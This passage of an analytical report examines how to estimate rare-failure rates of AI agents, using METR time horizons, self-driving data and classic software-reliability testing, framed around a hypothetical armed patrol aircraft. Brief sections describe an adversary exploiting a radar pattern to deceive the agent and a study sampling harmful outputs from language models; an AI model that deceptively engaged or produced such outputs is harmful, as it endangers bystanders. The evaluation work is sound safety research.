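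The tasks would also have to be very short, since even the best agents reach 99 percent only on short tasks, if at all. According to METR's page of current results, such tasks are harder to design, and reliable human times for them are harder to get. It is hard to think of 300 different ten-second software tasks, and if the tasks resemble each other, they may not include the kind that causes the agent to fail.

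Faulty tasks also distort estimates of the 99 percent horizon. If 2 percent of the tasks are impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or the scorer, no agent can score above 98 percent, and METR would have to estimate every agent's 99 percent horizon as zero. The same faults would barely affect the 50 percent horizon.

These are good reasons, and they apply to anyone else who calculates a 99 percent horizon from METR's data. The worked examples in the table above are useful for comparing formulas, but a contractor who cited one as evidence of reliability would be claiming more than METR is willing to.

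### Errors that don't depend on length

All three curves assume that an agent becomes perfect as tasks become short enough. Real agents might instead have an error floor, a small chance c of failing any task, however short. The success rate would then be

p(t) = (1 − c) × S(t)

where S(t) is any of the three curves. No task can have a success rate above 1 − c, so beyond that level the horizon doesn't exist.

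METR tested a version of this with c set at 0.5 percent, a figure based on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. METR says it didn't consider the exact value carefully. With this floor and the worked example's log-logistic curve, the 99 percent horizon falls from 44 seconds to about 15, and there is no 99.9 percent horizon.

The version with the floor predicted the left-out tasks about as well as the version without one. METR's data are therefore compatible with both an agent that approaches perfection on short tasks and one that never gets past 99.5 percent. METR observed that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, though flaws in the tasks could have caused some of these failures.

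An error floor of 0.5 percent can't apply to every task. The small model in Serval's experiment numbered records for 8,000 steps without a mistake when nobody interfered, which would be practically impossible with a 0.5 percent chance of error at each step. The floor probably varies with the kind of work. It could be much higher for identifying boats on radar than for counting, because of garbled images, missing signals, and contacts that really are ambiguous. Those problems remain even if the decision takes ten seconds instead of a minute.

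If the error rate per decision has a floor, splitting a mission into smaller pieces eventually makes it less reliable. With a floor of 0.5 percent and independent errors, an agent would complete at most 37 percent of 200-decision patrols without an error, however simple the decisions were. Splitting each decision in two would lower this limit to 13 percent, so the designer would need a way to catch errors.

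The floor matters even more for wrongful engagements. The strict version of the patrol requirement allowed 5 wrongful engagements per billion decisions, a rate a million times lower than an error floor of 0.5 percent. The agent could meet it only if no more than one in a million of its errors led to an attack.

Measuring a floor is more practical than measuring a 99 percent horizon because testers don't need to time people or choose a curve. The floor doesn't depend on task length, so they can look for it in the shortest decisions the agent will make, which are the easiest to repeat. The tests still need a realistic mix of radar contacts, including the rare and confusing ones, and enough trials to reveal failures that may happen only once in thousands of decisions.

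## Whether time-horizon trends predict rare failures

Nobody can measure an agent's 99.9999 percent horizon today, but because horizons keep growing, a buyer might expect rare failures to become rarer along with common ones. METR partly shares this expectation, arguing on its page of current results that the true horizon at higher reliability should follow a similar trend because the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar.

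### METR's argument

Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates.
2. Horizons at higher success rates grow in step with these two.
3. So horizons at 99 percent and above are growing at about the same rate.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which METR doesn't state explicitly. It holds if the curve of success against task length keeps its shape as agents improve. On all three curves in the previous section, the horizon at any success rate is the 50 percent horizon multiplied by a factor that depends only on that success rate and the curve's shape. If the shape stays fixed, doubling the 50 percent horizon doubles all the others. The worked example's log-logistic curve gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 99 percent horizon of 44 seconds, so an agent with the same slope and a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours would have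 a 99 percent horizon of 88 seconds.

Hamilton's fits partly support this premise, because the Weibull shape parameter k did not change systematically as models became more capable. METR's finding that one slope for all agents predicts new tasks at least as well as separate slopes also supports it. But Hamilton's k values for the best models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. If two models had the same 50 percent horizon but k values of 0.6 and 0.9, the task lengths at which they fail one time in a million would differ more than a thousandfold. Because the estimates vary so much, k could drift enough to matter without anyone noticing.

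### How fast horizons double

The 50 percent horizon has doubled every seven months or so since 2019, and faster in recent years. METR gives these doubling times for its older and newer task suites:

| Period | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mostly because the time-horizon estimates for GPT-4 fell and the estimate for GPT-5 rose. The 95 percent confidence interval for the newer suite's doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The newer suite's doubling time since 2019 uses METR's old estimates for the earliest models.

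*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers use a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

So far there is more evidence of acceleration than of slowing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) covers a METR study of Anthropic's internal data. By Anthropic's index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics,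 where developers can train models heavily because a computer can check the answers.

### One failure in a million

Suppose a buyer accepts METR's argument and wants an agent that fails a one-hour task once in a million attempts. Starting from a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the number of doublings needed depends on the curve:

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks failed today | 6% | 16% | 16% |
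| Fall in failures per doubling | 50% | 37% | 31% |
| Doublings needed | 16 | 26 | 32 |
| Years, at 89 days a doubling | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Years, at 3.6 months | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Years, at 131 days | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Years, at 196 days | 9 | 14 | 17 |

These figures show how much the answer depends on assumptions that METR's data can't settle, and are not forecasts. Uncertainty about the starting point matters little by comparison, because going from the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 hours) to the high end (66 hours) takes fewer than four doublings, or about 13 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

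The end of this extrapolation is hard to take literally. Under the constant-hazard curve, an agent that failed one in a million one-hour tasks would also complete half of all tasks that take a person about 350 working years. Under the log-logistic curve, those tasks would take 500,000 working years, and under the Weibull curve, 26 million. Either the way agents fail or what people mean by a task would surely change long before then.

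Agents are much closer to meeting the patrol's requirement for ordinary mission success, which allowed about 5 errors in 10,000 one-minute decisions. If those decisions are like METR's tasks, an agent with a 12-hour horizon needs its horizon to double about once more under constant hazard, seven times on the log-logistic curve and ten on the Weibull. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take between three months and three years. A buyer could reasonably plan around that range, then test whether the agent met the requirement.

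### When the shape changes

METR derives the 50 and 80 percent time horizons from the same curve, so their trends are weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. The two horizons can also grow at similar rates while the rate of rare failures changes quite differently.

METR's estimates for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, illustrate this. GPT-4 had a 50 percent horizon of 3.5 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 37 seconds. For Opus 4.6, METR's March fit gives 12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes. The rest of this table comes from putting those pairs into METR's formula:

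| Success rate | GPT-4 | Opus 4.6 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 min | 12 h | 206 times |
| 80% | 37 s | 1 h 10 min | 114 times |
| 99% | 0.7 s | 19 s | 29 times |
| 99.9% | 0.04 s | 0.4 s | 11 times |
| 99.9999% | 6 microseconds | 4 microseconds | fell by almost half |

Over those 35 months, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 4.5 months and the 80 percent horizon every 5.1 months. On the same curves, the 99 percent horizon doubled only every seven months, and the one-in-a-million horizon got shorter.

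This doesn't show that rare failures became more common. The microseconds have no physical meaning, and GPT-4's figures predate METR's March 2026 correction. If the 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 is an hour and a half, as in the worked example, the bottom row rises almost sevenfold instead of falling. A 20-minute difference in the 80 percent horizon, well within METR's uncertainty, is enough to reverse the trend at one in a million. The two horizons METR publishes therefore can't support a conclusion about failures that rare.

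METR makes its argument in reply to a question about 99 percent reliability, not 99.9999 percent. At 99 percent the premise is plausible, but Marcus is right that it is still a guess. He objects that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent and that the curves may not continue.

If agents have an error floor, longer time horizons won't keep making failures rarer. With the 0.5 percent floor that METR tried, an agent's 50 percent horizon could keep doubling without its failure rate on one-hour tasks ever falling below 0.5 percent. Better models may well have lower floors. If the floor halved whenever the 50 percent horizon doubled, about 12 doublings would bring it from 0.5 percent to one in a million. But we can't tell from METR's trend whether the floor falls that fast or whether it falls at all.

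### Reliability since 2024

Repeating tasks and watching how agents behave is a more direct way to find out whether reliability keeps up with capability. Rabanser and colleagues did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer-service jobs from τ-bench. (Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline jobs, so Rabanser and colleagues left those out.)

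Rabanser and colleagues had each model attempt every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a 20 percent probability. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They then calculated scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and averaged these into an overall reliability score.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though accuracy had risen substantially. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved. Larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents handled broken tools well but could still fail when someone rephrased a request. Their stated confidence moved closer to their average success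 rate, but on GAIA they got no better at identifying which answers were wrong. A patrol agent with the same weakness could correctly estimate that it misidentifies one contact in fifty but have little ability to tell which one to refer to an operator.

These results are evidence against the idea that reliability improves automatically with capability. They are weaker evidence about failure rates, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their scores to be independent of accuracy. For each task, the consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that fails all five attempts at a task gets a perfect 1, while an agent that succeeds in four of five gets 0.36. If a new model usually completes a task that the old model always failed, its consistency score for that task is lower even though it fails less often. Reliability scores can therefore stay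 flat while the number of failed missions falls.

The safety results matter more for a weapon, and they are more encouraging. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service jobs much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Financial errors, such as wrong refunds, were the most common kind. But another language model judged the violations, and 26 jobs with five attempts each make only 130 runs, so a single grave violation is a rate of 0.8 percent. The study can show that common violations are becoming less common, but it is too small to measure dangerous failures at rates of one in a thousand, let alone one in a million.

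### Other kinds of work

METR's trend comes from software tasks, which are unlike a patrol. In a follow-up study of other fields, METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. For visual computer use, where the agent looks at a screen and clicks on things, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

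If time horizons grow at similar rates across fields, a field with a shorter horizon will reach the same level later. A horizon 100 times shorter is about 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at 3.6 months per doubling. That delay is small compared with the differences between curves in the table above. A slower growth rate or a flatter curve would delay a programme far more.

Some kinds of work may not have a useful time horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would complete it. The price should roughly reflect how long the work takes a person, and METR's author says he doesn't know why the relationship is missing. Without a relationship between length and success, METR's formula can't estimate a meaningful time horizon. Radar contacts could easily be like this, since an operator may need the same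 thirty seconds for an easy contact as for a misleading one.

Agents also do worse on messy tasks, where goals are unclear or circumstances change. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic scorer. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether an ambiguous manoeuvre is hostile is a different task, but it also requires judgment, and no known answer is available during the flight to check it against.

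OpenAI estimates that agents' success rates in its own ordinary research work rose between March and October 2026, from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates by type of work for August to October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could account for some of the improvement.

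These percentages allow a rough check of METR's first premise outside its benchmark. If METR's formula applies, and typical tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Changing one success rate by one percentage point moves the 80 percent horizon by about four minutes, so the data don't establish that it didn't grow, but they also don't show it growing at the same rate as the 50 percent horizon.

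In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses OpenAI's monthly data to argue that the 80 percent horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He also finds that the benchmarks imply 80 percent horizons 33 times as long as he estimates for OpenAI and 41 times as long as he estimates for Google.

The size of those gaps is open to dispute. Naam derives his comparison figures, roughly nine and six hours, from a general capability index rather than from horizons METR measured, using a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80 percent horizon. OpenAI's estimates are also presumably for people who know the project, whereas METR's are for newcomers. Naam acknowledges that this difference could account for up to a factor of ten, which would leave unexplained gaps of only three or four times. OpenAI also counts a task as a success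 when the agent finishes without human help, which may be a stricter test than METR's.

Naam's point about growth is more serious for a weapon buyer, because a widening gap is a bigger problem than a delay. But it rests on only four months of data from one company, and the mix of tasks changed during that time.

Published success rates for language-model agents directing uncrewed vehicles are much scarcer. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a related case from Anthropic, which Clark co-founded. Claude Opus 4.7 controlled a robot on its own and completed all but one of a set of tasks in under ten minutes, while people helped by earlier models had needed about three hours. The agent knocked a ball away and failed to put it back where it had been, which people had also struggled to do. The demonstration is impressive, but a handful of tasks can't show how often rare failures occur, and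 hitting the ball was a small example of an action that the agent couldn't reliably undo.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of engineers trying to reduce a machine's rare failures. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. Eleven years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in Phoenix.

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Waymo reported one such disengagement for about every 1,200 miles in 2015 and one for about every 30,000 miles in 2020. The distance doubled about every 13 months, and the failure rate took 3.6 years to fall tenfold. More than a third of the improvement came in the first year. The figures are imperfect because companies decide for themselves which takeovers count and where to drive.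 METR's data on Tesla's driver-assistance software also show slower progress than in software tasks, at less than one doubling a year.

Waymo's published figures cover about 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. Its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80 percent fewer with any injury, than it estimates human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo did the comparison itself, though independent researchers have access to much of the data. Deaths are harder to assess, since American drivers cause only a little over one for every 100 million miles.

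Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving computer vision work until 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. He recalled a flawless ride in a Google car about a decade earlier, when a useful service was still years away.

Karpathy's rule and METR's argument have the same mathematical form. If the curve of success rate against task length keeps its shape and horizons double at a steady pace, each extra nine of reliability on a task of fixed length also takes about the same time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, each nine takes one year under constant hazard, a year and a half on the log-logistic curve and almost two years on the Weibull. Waymo's disengagement data suggest 3.6 years per nine. At that pace, an agent that fails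 16 percent of one-hour tasks would need about 19 years to reach one failure in a million.

Agents could well improve faster than self-driving cars did. Karpathy's rule concerns the amount of work, and AI systems now do part of it. Developers can also rerun a software task thousands of times overnight, while Waymo had to put cars on real streets to discover what it had missed. An armed patrol is more like the car in this respect, because its worst failures depend on rare encounters that developers may not have thought to simulate.

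Waymo's low average crash rate did not rule out rare failures. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin. A car drives most of its miles without meeting a stopped school bus, so a fault like this hardly affects the average, even if it occurs at every encounter.

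## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Testers can miss a fault like Waymo's school-bus problem by running too few trials. When a test produces no failures, a short formula gives the upper limit on the failure rate that the test supports. Checking a limit on wrongful engagements takes millions of trials, and engineers have argued for decades about whether anything can replace those trials.

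### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If that chance is 5 percent or less, an agent this unreliable would rarely produce a clean record. A tester who sees a clean record can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below p. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for n gives

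n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claimed limit | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Use in the patrol example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | Failed patrols |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | |
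| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | Wrongful engagements, per patrol |
| 5 in 1,000,000,000 | 600 million | 920 million | Wrongful engagements, per decision |

The bottom two rows show the same amount of testing, since 3 million patrols contain 600 million decisions. If 100 aircraft each flew one patrol a day, the test would take 82 years.

The rule protects the buyer but makes it hard for a contractor with a good agent to pass. An agent whose failure rate is a third of the limit has only a 37 percent chance of passing, and the rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the limit for a 95 percent chance. Buyers can reduce this problem by allowing some failures and running more trials. To support 90 percent mission reliability, an agent can fly 29 patrols with no failures, 46 with one or 61 with two. For rare failures, the requirement rises from 3/p trials with no failures to about 4.7/p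 with one and 6.3/p with two. The buyer has to choose among these plans before the test, because a contractor who can keep adding trials after each failure gets several chances to pass, and bad agents will then pass more than 5 percent of the time.

### A perfect score on METR's suite

No agent has completed every run on METR's 228 tasks. Even if one did, at six runs per task, its 1,368 successes would support only a failure rate below about 0.2 percent, assuming the runs were independent.

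But repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result. In the extreme case, all six runs of a task always agree, so five of them add no information. The test then has only 228 independent trials, and the limit rises to 1.3 percent.

GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon suggest something in between. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, never on another third, and about half the time on the rest, which gives two runs of the same task a correlation of two-thirds. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 5 × 2/3, which leaves the equivalent of about 316 independent runs and a limit of roughly 0.95 percent. Even this limit is optimistic, because many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks.

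Simulated patrols have the same weakness. A contractor could write 1,000 scenarios, replay each one 3,000 times and report 3 million clean patrols. If the scenario mostly determines whether the agent fails, the test supports an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, which is 3,000 times higher than one in a million. Replays measure how much the agent's behaviour varies in a given situation, but testing how it handles untried situations requires new scenarios.

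### Why very low rates resist testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical test can confirm the failure rates that aircraft software needs. Both worked at NASA. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Life-critical software may fail on at most about one in 10 million to one in a billion missions of one to ten hours.
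2. A test that only compares inputs with outputs gives information about the failure rate through failures and the time without them.
3. On average, the wait for a single failure is the mean time to failure divided by the number of copies on test.
4. No shortcut avoids that wait.

If the software is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion, its mean time to failure must be 10 billion hours. Ten thousand copies running continuously would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

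Much of the paper defends the fourth premise. One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs. One program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Similarly, extending METR's trend might predict when agents will reach one failure in a million, but a buyer would still need evidence that a particular agent had reached it.

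Another shortcut is to have three separately written programs vote. Suppose each one fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But shared mistakes could make two fail together once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the problem. Engineers who assumed independence would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

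The third premise is the weakest for an agent. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can confirm very low failure rates for a system that rarely has to act and can be run much faster than real time. They had in mind flight controls that process ten or more inputs a second, whereas the patrol agent makes 200 decisions in six hours. If each decision takes ten seconds to simulate, 1,000 copies could get through 600 million in about 70 days. That would be expensive, but a weapon programme could easily afford it.

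Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the software. The simulated contacts have to resemble real ones closely enough for the test results to apply to real missions.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should make an assessor believe. They assume that software has a constant but unknown failure rate, that the assessor starts with essentially no opinion about it, and that the software then runs for a time t₀ without failing. By Bayes' rule, which updates beliefs in light of evidence, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

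t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run without a failure has an even chance of running just as long again without one. After 1,000 patrols without a failure, the chance of completing another 1,000 without one is 50 percent, and the chance of completing another million is about 0.1 percent.

An assessor who wants to be more confident needs evidence other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds and found each too weak. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, their formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next one only a 92 percent chance of success. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may leave out something important about the world. Combining this evidence helps somewhat, but not nearly enough to establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

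Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

Littlewood and Strigini's most useful suggestion is to design the rest of the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the zero-failure rule, verifying a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible.

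Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) made the argument famous by applying it to self-driving cars. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, assumed a constant and independent risk on every mile, and counted only test driving as evidence. Showing that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

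Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent is harder still, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car causes no more of them than people do. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 127 million driverless miles, the record would support an upper limit of only about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

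### What testers know beforehand

A participant in an engineers' mailing-list discussion objected that Kalra and Paddock's fleet is absurdly small, since 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what evidence could justify mass operation in the first place. He compared this with certifying a new airliner, when regulators have to judge whether that type will be as safe as most others have been.

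Strigini's point applies even more strongly to an armed aircraft. Its owner could avoid part of the problem by flying a large fleet unarmed and recording when each agent would have fired. These flights would test the agents on real contacts in real weather, but they might not show how an enemy would react to armed aircraft.

A better objection is that nobody starts with complete ignorance, because designers add safeguards, analyse them and run simulations before the first road test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a way to use such evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and much of that would be guesswork. The conservative method needs only one belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than an engineering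 goal. It then uses whichever distribution consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic answer.

Let θ be the confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is at most ε. If the test produces no failures, the number of trials needed for confidence c in a limit p is about

n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate. If testers began 90 percent confident that a car met this goal, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, instead of 275 million. If they began only 10 percent confident, they would need 476 million.

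For the patrol aircraft, suppose the goal is one wrongful engagement in 100 million patrols and the limit is one in a million:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean patrols needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | none |

The bottom row shows that the reduction in testing comes from the assessor's prior confidence. Someone already 95 percent sure that the agent meets the stricter goal needs no test to be 95 percent sure that it meets the looser limit. Conservative Bayesian inference prevents an assessor from adding hidden optimism to a stated belief, but the belief itself may still be wrong. For a language model alone, 90 percent confidence in a failure rate of one in 100 million would be very hard to defend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem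 that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

A failure also sharply increases the testing the method requires. In one example, a single death raises the requirement to almost 3.9 billion miles, about 16 times the figure from a classical test. A programme that adopts the method because it needs fewer trials should also have to accept the larger requirement after a failure.

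Software reliability may still be measurable at ordinary levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Engineers who only follow a standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk. For a patrol agent, 30,000 varied simulated encounters would be a sensible minimum, though they can't establish a failure rate of one in a million.

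### When a large test counts for less

The zero-failure rule assumes that testers recognise every failure. If a scorer misses 90 percent of wrongful engagements, 3 million patrols with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100,000, not one in a million. False alarms are less dangerous but take time to check. A scorer that wrongly reports an error in one decision out of 10,000 would raise 60,000 false alarms over 600 million decisions. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours of skilled work.

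Benchmarks are often far less accurate than that. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks because wrong answers and ambiguous wording hid the models' real mistakes. Leading models still failed some elementary mathematics word problems on the cleaned versions. A buyer interested in rare failures has to check each of the last few failures on an easy benchmark, because some may be the model's mistakes even though people tend to blame the benchmark.

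The records also need enough detail to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only four failures, an assessor can't tell how many were of each kind. They show that even trying to use such coarse data cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. In a patrol log, "misidentified contact" could mean that the agent mistook a fishing boat for a warship or a warship for a fishing boat, and only the first error leads directly to a wrongful engagement.

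#### Updates

Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero whenever a developer replaces the language model, changes its instructions or gives it a new tool. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, so even repaired software needs a long run of trials without failure.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record survives if the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed:

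| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old version had strong evidence that it met the engineering goal, while the new one has only a comparison with its predecessor. A weapon programme that updates its agent every few months could easily have to keep retesting for as long as it runs.

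#### The operational profile

Tests support a claim about actual use only if they reproduce the operational profile, which is the mix of conditions the system will meet in use. Suppose testers simulate 3 million patrols without a wrongful engagement, but only one patrol in 100 has fog. The 30,000 foggy patrols support an upper limit of one wrongful engagement per 10,000 patrols in fog. If a fifth of real patrols meet fog, the test can't rule out an overall rate of about one in 50,000, even though 3 million patrols seemed enough to support a limit of one in a million.

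The testers could correct this by simulating more fog, but they can't simulate conditions they haven't thought of. The profile may also change when the aircraft moves to another sea or fishermen start using a new kind of boat. Zhao and colleagues treat a move to a new city like a software update, and the same numbers apply.

#### An enemy who looks for failures

An adversary makes the failure rate harder to estimate because there may be no fixed rate. Suppose a pattern of radar reflections makes the agent mistake a fishing boat for a warship, and occurs naturally in one out of 10 billion decisions. A test of 600 million typical decisions has a 94 percent chance of missing it. An enemy who finds the pattern can reproduce it on every patrol by putting reflectors on a fishing boat.

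Testers can still measure how hard the agent is to deceive, for example by recording how many hours a skilled team with a copy of it needs to find a trick that works. They should report that figure separately from failures per patrol. A buyer who needs protection from deliberate deception should state a separate requirement for it.

### Reaching rarer failures

Testers need far fewer tests if they concentrate on situations where failures are likely. Suppose only one patrol in 100 contains an encounter that could lead to a wrongful engagement. A limit of one wrongful engagement per million patrols is then a limit of one per 10,000 such encounters, and confirming it takes 30,000 encounters without a wrongful engagement instead of 3 million patrols. This works only if the other 99 patrols carry no risk of a wrongful engagement.

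Importance sampling is the general version of this idea. Testers make dangerous events more common than they are in reality, then give each failure a weight to correct for the change:

weight = probability in actual use / probability in the test

If an event happens once in 100,000 patrols but testers include it in half of their simulations, each resulting failure counts as 0.00002 of a failure. The average of these weighted failures is the correct failure rate, provided the testers know the real probability and include every kind of event that can cause a failure. If they think an event happens once in 100,000 patrols but it actually happens once in 1,000, they will underestimate the failures it causes by a factor of 100.

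#### Driving tests

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this to cars. They trained simulated drivers to perform dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in sharply, when these were most likely to cause a crash. To make the training manageable, they removed the long uneventful stretches between safety-critical moments. They weighted each crash by how likely real drivers were to behave that way.

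Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on closed tracks, with simulated traffic around it. They report that their method speeds up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A similar gain would reduce 3 million patrols to between 30 and 3,000. But they could work out the weights from extensive recordings of ordinary driving. Nobody has comparable recordings of how fishing crews behave near armed drones, let alone how an enemy would behave in the next war. Salako and Muhammad similarly say that accelerated methods usually require detailed data or a validated simulation.

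Adaptive stress testing is a good way to find faults worth fixing, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur. A search program changes the simulated surroundings step by step and gets a reward for causing a failure through a plausible series of events. Engineers have used the method on ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, to look for likely paths to mid-air collisions. An unsuccessful search proves little, since the program may have missed failures that exist.

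#### Rare outputs from one prompt

Language models add another source of rare failures, because the same input can produce different outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the model generated 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the requests.

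Brute-force sampling takes many samples to measure a low failure rate, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force.

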